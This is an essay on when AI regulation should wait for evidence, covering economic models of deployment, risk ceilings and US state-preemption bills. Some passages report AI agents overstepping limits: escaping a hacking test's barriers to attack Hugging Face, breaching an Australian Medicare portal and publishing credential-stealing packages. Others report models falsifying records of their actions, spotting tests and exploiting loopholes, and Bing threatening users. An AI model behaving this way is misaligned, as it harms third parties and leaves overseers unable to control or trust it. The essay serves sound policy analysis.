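As with nuclear reactors, a record without accidents gives little assurance of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions and broke apart on its tenth. A shuttle with a 28% chance of failure on each flight would still have about a 5% chance of completing nine flights in a row, so by the usual statistical standard, nine successes rule out only failure rates above 28%.

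Testing models before release could provide evidence without a disaster, but a model that passes may still have dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

Smaller incidents are more informative. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the test involved about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They got round the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and some falsified the records of what they had done. People regained control, so this wasn't the scenario that Bengio and colleagues describe, but it was a chance to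 learn about that scenario while the harm was bearable.

Legislators can learn about loss of control before it happens from near misses, if there are any and somebody reports them. But they can't assume that a small accident will come before a large one.

The main objection is that this reasoning could justify any restriction, because it invokes an unlimited harm of unknown probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. They are right that no record supports an estimate of 1% or 20%, but none supports an estimate of zero either. As in McEvoy's work on lead, the possibility of irreversible harm is a good reason to take inexpensive precautions, but whether it justifies expensive ones remains in dispute.

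### Who holds the evidence

The case for waiting depends on legislators knowing more later. They learned about fake nudes because victims complained and journalists could visit the websites. But when an accident happens inside an AI company, often only the company knows about it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". An Australian legislator waiting that winter for evidence of what AI agents do to government systems would not have known about the most relevant incident.

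A month earlier OpenAI's agents had flooded a public library of software written in the Ruby language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, but LawAI found that it didn't report the Ruby incident. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the Australian one. It may not have had to report either, because the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers mainly deaths, serious injuries, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers seem to read "property" as physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The European Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

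Even invited inspectors can't always pass on what they learn. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It would not have been surprised by a rate as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times the old one.

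How fast AI research is accelerating matters a great deal to legislators deciding whether to wait. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

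An earlier disclosure had also been incomplete. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that it had already exceeded that factor. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by July.

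Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, and the company had let METR investigate when no law required it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised the company for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report, but he also urged Congress to subpoena the full version. Legislators could then see the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors. They would have to act to get it, whether by subpoena, a disclosure law or some other means, because waiting would not reveal the redacted material.

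### How much proof should legislators ask for?

Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Legislators who act too early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

This resembles the Collingridge dilemma but isn't the same. Regulators who act early not only know too little, as in Collingridge's version, but may also get locked into the rules they write. Collingridge worried that waiting would make a technology hard to control, whereas Bengio and colleagues worry about what happens to people in the meantime. If regulators could switch off a hacking tool at any moment, they would have no trouble controlling it, but it would still do damage until they did.

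Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof can keep legislators waiting indefinitely. The evidence is biased because companies publish what suits them, some harms are hard to measure, and technology companies pay for much of the research. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong.

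The paper also compares opposition to AI regulation with a tactic used by tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent decades urging governments to wait for more research before acting. It prints three quotations without attribution and asks readers to guess their origin. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 article against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter opposing an AI safety bill in California.

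The quotations sound alike, but that doesn't show that the 2024 letter was wrong. Casper and colleagues chose disputes that the doubters lost, much as the European Environment Agency chose disasters that somebody had predicted. Anyone who asked for better evidence against saccharin in 1977 would have used similar words and been right.

Their better argument distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The authors accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, protecting whistleblowers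 and reporting incidents. In February 2025, Britain had adopted only one of them, a government institute that studies AI risks.

Opponents reply that a low standard of proof allows rules based on speculation. In 2019, fears about GPT-2 could have led a legislature to ban publishing any text generator as good as that one. Hobbyists now build such models as an exercise. The ban would have done no good, and companies that sold access to closed models would have had a reason to defend it. Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2024 article Casper and colleagues criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal", so the two sides are closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

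They still disagree about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the burden of some extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That is plausible for a few rich developers who have already promised to do most of what the rules would require. It was less true of Colorado's first AI law, which imposed process rules on any company that used AI for important decisions. Legislators repealed those rules before they produced any evidence.

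In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill that the letter had opposed, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. But LawAI points out that most kinds of incident count as critical only if they cause physical harm or very large losses. If an agent escapes from a test and attacks another company's computers, its developer often won't have to report it unless somebody is injured. After the attack on Hugging Face, the state ordered officials to propose a wider definition of a critical incident.

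## Under what conditions does waiting pay?

Waiting to deploy a technology is worthwhile if people will learn about its harms in the meantime and could not easily undo the deployment. Similarly, waiting to pass a law is worthwhile only if the law would be hard to undo and the delay would bring useful evidence. Economists have modelled both choices, and since 2023 several have applied their models to AI. They disagree about whether to slow down, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

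### Two choices that are hard to undo

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. The idea comes from environmental economics, particularly Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government could flood a wild valley to make a reservoir. The reservoir brings a net gain of £10 million if the valley's wildlife is common and a net loss of £8 million if the wildlife is irreplaceable. The two are equally likely, so building now has an expected value of £1 million. But if a survey will settle the question within a year, the government can wait and build only if the wildlife is common. Before subtracting the cost of a year's delay, waiting has an expected value of £5 million, so the option value is £4 million.

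The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls this gain quasi-option value and says it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Waiting would only delay the risk if the survey could never settle the question. The government would also have little reason to wait if it could drain the reservoir cheaply and the wildlife would return.

A law can be irreversible too. In *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001) compared passing a law to buying a machine, because legislators cannot recover the cost if the law turns out to be a mistake. According to Fagan and Khan, this argument favours delay when the cost of lawmaking is unrecoverable, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the law will be worth more later, and its immediate benefits are small. By 2020, a ban on nudification apps no longer met the last condition, because it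 would have protected people straight away. The 2004 version of the paper also allows for legislators learning something from passing a law immediately, as they might from a duty to report incidents.

Deploying AI and legislating about it both close off options, so option value can be a reason for caution about either. A simple calculation puts the two on the same scale. Let *p* be the chance that a technology is harmful, *C* the unrecoverable cost of a law, and *H* the lasting harm that the technology would do while the government waits. Assume that waiting will reveal the truth and that the law works. A government that legislates now pays *C* whatever happens. A government that waits pays nothing if the technology is harmless, but *H* + *C* if it is harmful. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average if

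*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

If the chance of harm is 30% and a law costs £10 million, waiting is better when the harm done in the meantime would be less than about £23 million. If the law costs only £1 million, the limit falls to about £2.3 million. Entrenchment raises the harm from waiting, *H*, because a late law must undo more, and rule lock-in raises the cost of the law, *C*. People who agree about *p* can therefore still disagree about timing if they differ on whether entrenched technology or locked-in law is the greater worry.

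Legislators can also lower *C* by writing less precise laws. Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, treated vagueness as a form of flexibility and found that the more precise a rule is, the more legislators gain by waiting to adopt it. A duty to take "reasonable precautions" will last longer than a precise threshold of 10^25 operations, which is soon out of date, so legislators have less reason to postpone the duty. However, companies then have to guess what a court will consider reasonable.

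### When evidence comes with time

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the valley would arrive whether or not anyone developed it. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) called this "independent learning". It corresponds to learning by waiting, in which research and time reveal a technology's harms without wider deployment.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) made the same assumption about AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In their numerical example, the estimated chance of a disaster starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after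 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss. With the values that the authors chose for their example, the condition is

*N* − *O* > *p* × *a* × *s* × [ *O*/(*r* − *g*) + (*D* − 1) × *N*/(*r* − *G*) ]

On the left, *N* and *O* are what the sector produces in a year with the new and the old technology, so the difference is the immediate gain. On the right, *p* is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is on its way, *a* is the chance that it arrives in a given year if it is (5%), and *s* is the chance that the sector is then stuck (50%). The square brackets contain the size of the loss. The first term is the future output of the old technology, which a stuck sector gives up. The second is the damage it suffers every year, which is *D* times its own output and more than it produces. Economists discount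 future amounts at a rate *r* (4%), but the old technology's output grows at *g* (2%) and the new one's at *G*. The closer growth is to the discount rate, the more future amounts count.

Adoption should therefore be gradual. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch first, and the others should follow as the risk appears to fall. Acemoglu and Lensman found that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

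| Stage of adoption | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of sectors have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Society takes longer to adopt a better technology because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology. The safest sectors still switch sooner when growth is faster, because the gain from switching builds up more quickly. But for a stuck sector with damage of three times its output, the future net damage equals about 143 years of today's output if growth is 2.6%, and 1,000 years if it is 3.8%. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the benefit lies far in the future.

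The argument for gradual adoption doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, but the conclusion that it should take decades does. In this model, adoption falls towards zero as the growth rate nears the 4% discount rate, and a growth rate of 3.8% is very close to that. The speed of learning matters even more. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive. If it took two, the same equation would allow full adoption after about 12 years at the lower growth rate, because people could learn much sooner from the absence of a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that these values are hugely uncertain.

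The finding that faster growth calls for slower adoption also depends on the assumption that damage grows with the technology's abilities. When Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a fixed amount of damage in their online appendix, faster growth called for faster adoption. The same happens if the damage is smaller than what the technology produces. They think AI's dangers mostly do grow with its abilities, since a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. This is plausible for disinformation and hacking, but less so for hiring, where a more capable program doesn't necessarily reject more people unfairly. Rapid progress is therefore a reason to adopt AI more slowly for some uses but not for others.

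In this model, companies left alone would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They might also start with one of the most dangerous uses, since a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but a government would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. A cruder policy is to bar the most dangerous sectors from adopting it until the risk looks lower. Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as a foundation for the AI Act's stricter rules on high-risk uses.

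### When evidence comes only from deployment

Sometimes nobody can learn much about a technology without deploying it. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, showed that the case for delay can then become a case for speed. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks researchers can't find out in a laboratory whether AI will replace workers, disrupt schools or spread misinformation. These harms depend on how millions of people respond. Laboratory tests work better for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory.

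His model has two periods, and a government chooses how much of a technology to deploy in each. The numbers here are illustrative. Full deployment brings a benefit of 1 in each period. The technology has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case full deployment also does damage of 3, for a net loss of 2. Partial deployment reduces the benefit and any damage in proportion. The government values a gain in the second period at 0.9 times the same gain now. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share deployed, from zero with no deployment to 100% with full deployment.

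Let *x* be the share deployed in the first period. The expected gain in that period is 0.1*x*, since the benefit is *x* and the expected damage is 0.3 × 3*x*. In the second period there are three possibilities:

- The technology is harmless (70%). The government deploys it fully and gains 1.
- It is harmful and the harm has come to light (30% × *x*). If deployment is reversible, the government stops and gains nothing. If not, it remains stuck with *x* and loses 2*x*.
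- It is harmful but nobody has noticed (30% × (1 − *x*)). The government deploys it fully and loses 2.

With reversible deployment, the average over these possibilities is 0.7 − 0.6(1 − *x*), or 0.1 + 0.6*x*. Multiplying by 0.9 and adding the first period gives a total of

0.09 + 0.64*x*

This rises with *x*, so the government should deploy everything at once, for a total of 0.73. Deployment brings an immediate gain and reveals any harm in time to stop.

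With irreversible deployment, discovering the harm costs 2*x*, which takes another 0.54*x*² off the total:

0.09 + 0.64*x* − 0.54*x*²

The best *x* is 0.64 ÷ 1.08, or about 59%, which gives a total of 0.28. Deploying more would reveal more, but it would also leave more damage in place if the results were bad.

Now suppose that the government learns by waiting, and that research during the first period has a 60% chance of detecting a harm if there is one, however much the government deploys. Early deployment no longer teaches anything. Each unit still earns 0.1 in the first period, but there is an 18% chance (60% of 30%) that research will find a harm and the government will be stuck with a loss of 2 per unit. After discounting, that costs 0.324, so the total is

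0.414 − 0.224*x*

The best *x* is zero, so the government should deploy nothing in the first period and, unless research has found a harm, everything in the second. The research doesn't have to be very good, because waiting is the best choice whenever the chance of detection is above about 19%.

If the chance of harm is 45% instead of 30%, full reversible deployment has an expected loss of 0.35 in the first period. But the 55% chance that the technology proves harmless and earns 1 in the second period is worth 0.495 now, so the experiment is still worth making. Irreversible deployment of any amount has a negative expected total. The table gives the best choice for the first period in each case, with the expected total for both periods in brackets.

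| | 30% chance of harm | 45% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing, reversible | Deploy everything (0.73) | Deploy everything (0.15) |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | Deploy 59% (0.28) | Deploy nothing (0) |
| Learning by waiting, irreversible | Deploy nothing yet (0.41) | Deploy nothing yet (0.17) |

Anyone checking these results against the 2024 draft of the paper, Gans (2024), will find mistakes in two of its formulas. One would make full reversible deployment worthwhile up to a 90% chance of harm, but the limit calculated from the payoffs is about 49%.

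When deployment is irreversible and the government learns by doing, it should deploy everything if the chance of harm is below 21%. Above that, the best share to deploy falls gradually to about 41% as the chance of harm approaches 37.5%, where it drops abruptly to zero. Between 33% and 37.5%, the government should run a limited experiment even though it expects to lose money in the first period, because the result may justify full deployment later.

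The model's two extremes help to sort actual cases. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, and laboratory tests won't reveal everything customers will ask. This case is close to reversible learning by doing, where Gans's argument for speed is strongest. Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible, and the developer can test the model's hacking ability beforehand, so the argument for waiting is stronger. AI companions for lonely people are harder to classify. A company can switch one off, but the harm may take years to appear and users may not recover quickly.

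Governments can also change which case a technology falls into. With a 30% chance of harm, if better security and emergency planning cut the possible damage from 3 to 2, full deployment becomes the best choice even when it is irreversible. Gans (2024), in the newspaper-style article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommended more small-scale experiments, which can reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) developed a similar idea in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, where the regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must test it in a controlled setting. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the system.

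A trial is a compromise between learning by doing and learning by waiting, but it can miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses a product. For example, a trial in a few classrooms could show whether AI helps pupils to write, but not how it would affect exams and employers once every pupil had it.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work by Economic Policy, the journal that published it, concludes that a pause makes sense mainly as time to learn about the harms. This is a useful test for any proposed delay. A government that wants to wait three years should be able to name the research that will take place in that time and explain why the research doesn't need wider deployment.

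### A limit on speed

Real regulators learn from deployment and from the passage of time, and they rarely know how much they will learn from each. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. The company learns whether the technology is good or bad as the technology spreads and as time passes. It may know more than the regulator, and it either cares less about harm than society does or gains more from success.

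In the paper's model, the rule with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, meaning that it leaves society better off than any other rule would if the company's knowledge and motives were as unhelpful as they could be. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information. It then forbids the company to go faster and revises the limit as new evidence arrives.

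Gans's irreversible case shows why this works. With a 30% chance of harm, the regulator would deploy 59% in the first period and the rest in the second if no harm came to light. Suppose the company would bear only a quarter of society's net loss. If it knows no more than the regulator, it will want to deploy everything at once, but the limit will hold it to 59%, as the regulator planned. If its own tests have already revealed the harm, it will expect a loss and deploy nothing, which is better for society than the regulator's plan. A company less cautious than society will deploy less than the limit allows only if it has a reason that society would share.

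Koh and Sanguanmoo also asked whether the regulator would keep to its rule. Some other rules give the same guarantee, but they reward the company for going right up to the limit. A regulator would later want to cancel the reward, because a company that stops short has probably learned something worrying. Of the rules with the best guarantee, the plain speed limit is the only one the regulator would have no reason to rewrite later, apart from the updates for new evidence that the rule already allows. This matters for AI because companies invest years ahead and won't plan around a rule they expect the government to abandon.

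The limit gives a good worst case, but it also applies to companies that have already proved to themselves that their products are safe, so society loses some of the benefit. The model also assumes that the company loses something whenever society does, which isn't true of a website that earns its money from fake nudes. And the regulator needs a way to measure how far a company has scaled up. It could use the number of users or the amount of computing power, but developers can make an AI system more capable without increasing either.

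### When waiting buys time for safety research

Delay can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not the Gans of the two-period model), examined this benefit in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026). Gan asked whether a regulator could make two promises about advanced AI at once. The first is to cap the monthly risk of a catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. The second is to let no stage of development come more than 12 months late, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead.

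Gan writes the monthly risk as

(*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of operating a model of a given ability for a month, *k* is the danger of moving to a more capable one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Every 0.69 added to *S* halves the risk. Slower development lowers the monthly danger from new models, but a company then spends more months operating each model. Unless *S* grows in the meantime, slowing down may not reduce the total risk.

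In Gan's main scenario, going from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months if they used all of the company's computing power, so they would need at least 17.2 months. They have 30, counting the extra year. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months would be too short, and no rule could keep both promises.

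He also found a plan that does keep them if research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then develops its models at the original pace. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and nearly all the rest can go to safety. With research 69% as productive, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, most of it early on, because they get no service until development ends in month 30. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of what he assumes, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

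Gan acknowledges that these figures rest on judgements. The 75%, the 18 months and the one-year lead come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that proposes limits on the pace of AI development. He chose the productivity of safety research to match the group's guess that strict oversight would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Other estimates of the starting risk are much lower, with medians of 5% to 10% in the surveys of AI researchers he cites. A lower starting risk doesn't change the 57% and 69% limits, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion, but it does change how much the sacrifice achieves. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so a regulator can't tell which side of either limit it is on.

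The scenario is more useful for showing when delay fails. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that holds capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company takes longer to pass through the dangerous stages. Gan values an extra month of waiting as

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of operating the current model while development stands still. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. By month 16 of the 18, little danger lies ahead and the current model is itself dangerous, so an extra month makes things worse.

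A later pause can be better, though. If more capable models triple the productivity of safety research, and half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to later ones, the best time for a 12-month pause moves from the start to about month nine. A regulator considering a pause therefore needs to know whether this year's safety research will still apply to next year's models.

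A ceiling on monthly risk also provides less protection than it seems to. Gan's ceiling is about 5% a month for the whole industry. If the risk stayed at that level for 30 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. His plan does much better only because the risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

### What the models leave out

Each of these models has either a single government or a regulator facing a single company. Gan's deadline represents a rival country, but the rival never reacts. Competition between countries weakens the case for waiting if the harm crosses borders, because a country that holds back while its neighbour publishes a dangerous AI model gives up the benefits and still suffers the damage.

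But a rival's haste can also make waiting more attractive. If one country deploys AI in its schools, others can wait and learn from the results. Small countries often regulate medicines this way, relying on evidence from larger ones. This approach works only for harms that stay within the country deploying the AI, and only if that country publishes what it finds.

Lobbying affects the evidence itself. In Gans's model, the harm either comes to light or doesn't, and nobody can hide it. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* models an adviser who chooses what information to collect and disclose, and who may want the decision-maker to delay, as companies often want their regulators to. The prospect of more information makes waiting more valuable to the decision-maker, so the adviser can win a delay by promising more evidence. A company that says its safety study will be ready next year may be sincere,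 but its promise can still delay regulation. Regulators can protect themselves by agreeing in advance on what the study will measure and what they will do if it is late.

Weak regulators may be the most serious omission, because the argument for rapid deployment depends on noticing harm and stopping it. In the two-period example, full deployment always reveals a harm. If the regulator would notice it only half the time, then with reversible deployment and a 45% chance of harm, the expected total falls from a gain of 0.15 to a loss of 0.26, and the government should deploy nothing. Deployment is worthwhile only if the regulator has at least an 82% chance of noticing the harm and would then withdraw the technology before the second period begins. American regulators fell far short of this with leaded petrol, even though almost every driver used it.

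## How do optimists and pessimists about AI risk use the two ideas?

Optimists and pessimists about AI risk both accept that law moves more slowly than AI. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who distrusts predictions of doom, wrote in *The AI Future* (2026) that government policies "are not designed to move at the speed of AI". Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that AI is "already too fast for our institutions to keep pace today". Frazier sees the gap as a chance to improve how legislators write laws, while Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI down.

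Optimists and pessimists disagree about which half of Collingridge's dilemma matters more. Optimists worry about the information problem, because they think legislators who act now will probably guess wrong and that people can correct companies' mistakes later. Pessimists want to slow down the technology as well as speed up the law. Their concern is the power problem, that by the time legislators know what AI does, nobody will be able to control it.

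### The gap as protection for innovation

Downes, who gave the pacing problem its best-known form, mostly welcomed it. Thierer remarked in 2018 that for Downes it was more like a "pacing benefit". On this view, the lag between technology and regulation gives inventors a few years to try things without asking permission, and closing it would prevent experiments whose value nobody could have predicted.

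Thierer gave three causes for the gap: inventors combine existing technologies into new ones, people quickly absorb new tools and then want better ones, and governments have become worse at adapting. The public's appetite for new tools suggests a reply to the power problem. The entrenchment Collingridge described may partly be people growing fond of something useful, in which case some of the resistance to late regulation would come from satisfied customers. This explanation fits the ChatGPT users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but not leaded petrol, because drivers never chose the additive and didn't know it was harming their children.

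Thierer called himself a soft determinist, meaning he thought that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure, so it isn't beyond control. He expected societies to "muddle through" as they had before, with more soft law and less formal regulation. He also complained that scholars who want early control cite the dilemma and call for "anticipatory governance" but rarely explain how it would work. That complaint was largely fair in 2018, but it is out of date now that pessimists have published proposals with percentages and dates.

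### Slow diffusion and strong defences

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society through the same slow process as other normal technologies, such as electricity and the internet, not that AI is unimportant.

Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, a few customers try them, and eventually organisations rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, which took decades. Similarly, a hospital has to test an AI system, train its staff and settle who is liable for errors, and a more capable model doesn't by itself make that work faster. At each stage of diffusion, people also see what goes wrong while few of them depend on the product. If diffusion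 works this way, Collingridge's dilemma is much less severe, because people learn about a technology's problems before it becomes entrenched. Narayanan put the timescale at "decades" in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, and advised policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion".

Slow diffusion doesn't protect against criminals, who can adopt AI without going through a procurement process. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore make a different argument about misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), also published by the Knight Institute. They compare two strategies. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands, which they consider brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Resilience means spreading defences across society, so that hospitals repair their software and laboratories check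 who is ordering dangerous DNA. The short lag between closed and open models supports their argument. If a model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best ones on sale, restricting the leading American companies won't keep an ability scarce for long.

But three months is also very little time to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan say policymakers must "get their act together and invest heavily in improving resilience", or they will have to take more extreme and less effective measures later. The pacing problem threatens this remedy too, because a legislature that is too slow to regulate AI may also be too slow to pay for thousands of hospitals to replace their computers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who are more optimistic about AI than about governments, called resilience "the most neglected component today"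 and said institutions needed serious reform.

Narayanan has also said what would change his mind. At a conference in July 2026, he said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. He published the talk as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

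The argument is narrower than its slogan. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, pointed out that it doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Someone could fully agree with *AI as Normal Technology* and still think the EU should have banned nudification apps in 2019.

### From a moratorium to a minimum standard

If legislators don't know enough to regulate well, they could promise to wait until they do. Thierer proposed such a "learning period" for AI in 2024. The phrase comes from private spaceflight. In 2004 the US Congress barred the aviation regulator from making safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft, except in response to a death, a serious injury or a near miss, so that companies could gain experience first.

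In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would be hardest on small companies, and that one large state could in effect regulate the whole country, since developers don't want to build a different model for each state. Opponents replied that Congress had no law to replace the ones it was suspending. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

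The idea came back in several forms. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes most of them.

| Date | Proposal | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the House budget bill | Very little that was specific to AI |
| December 2025 | Executive order by the president | Pass AI laws, but risk a federal lawsuit and the loss of some broadband money |
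| June 2026 | Draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Regain after three years the powers that the bill suspended |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Obernolte and co-sponsored by Trahan | Regulate companies that use AI, protect children and apply general laws, but add no new duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision of that act | Keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does |

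Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act came from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). None of these bills has become law, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

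The 2025 moratorium would have stopped legislation for ten years without setting up a way to learn in the meantime. It didn't require companies to report accidents or publish test results, and it would have ended the states' own experiments, which are a source of evidence. The FRONTIER Act fits the learning argument better, because Congress would limit the states only in areas where it required large developers to disclose information.

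Trahan's revision drops the waiting. She calls it "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law sets a minimum and overrides only weaker state laws. Over eighteen months, the leading proposal changed from banning state rules without setting federal ones to setting federal rules and allowing stronger state ones. Somebody would still have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state rule requiring developers to publish every weakness they found in a model might protect customers but also help hackers.

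### Slowing the technology

When Marchant looked for remedies to the pacing problem in 2011, he dismissed the idea of slowing down science, but pessimists about AI have revived it. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The institute also asked developers to help policymakers speed up AI governance. The signatories wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", but no leading company paused its training.

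That condition is subject to the information problem. Collingridge thought nobody could justify a decision about a new technology in advance, so he would have expected the signatories' condition never to be met. He might have preferred the six-month limit, since a short pause is easy to end.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". He argued that the models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considered today's models much more informative, and thought that an extra year or two, if companies spent it on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

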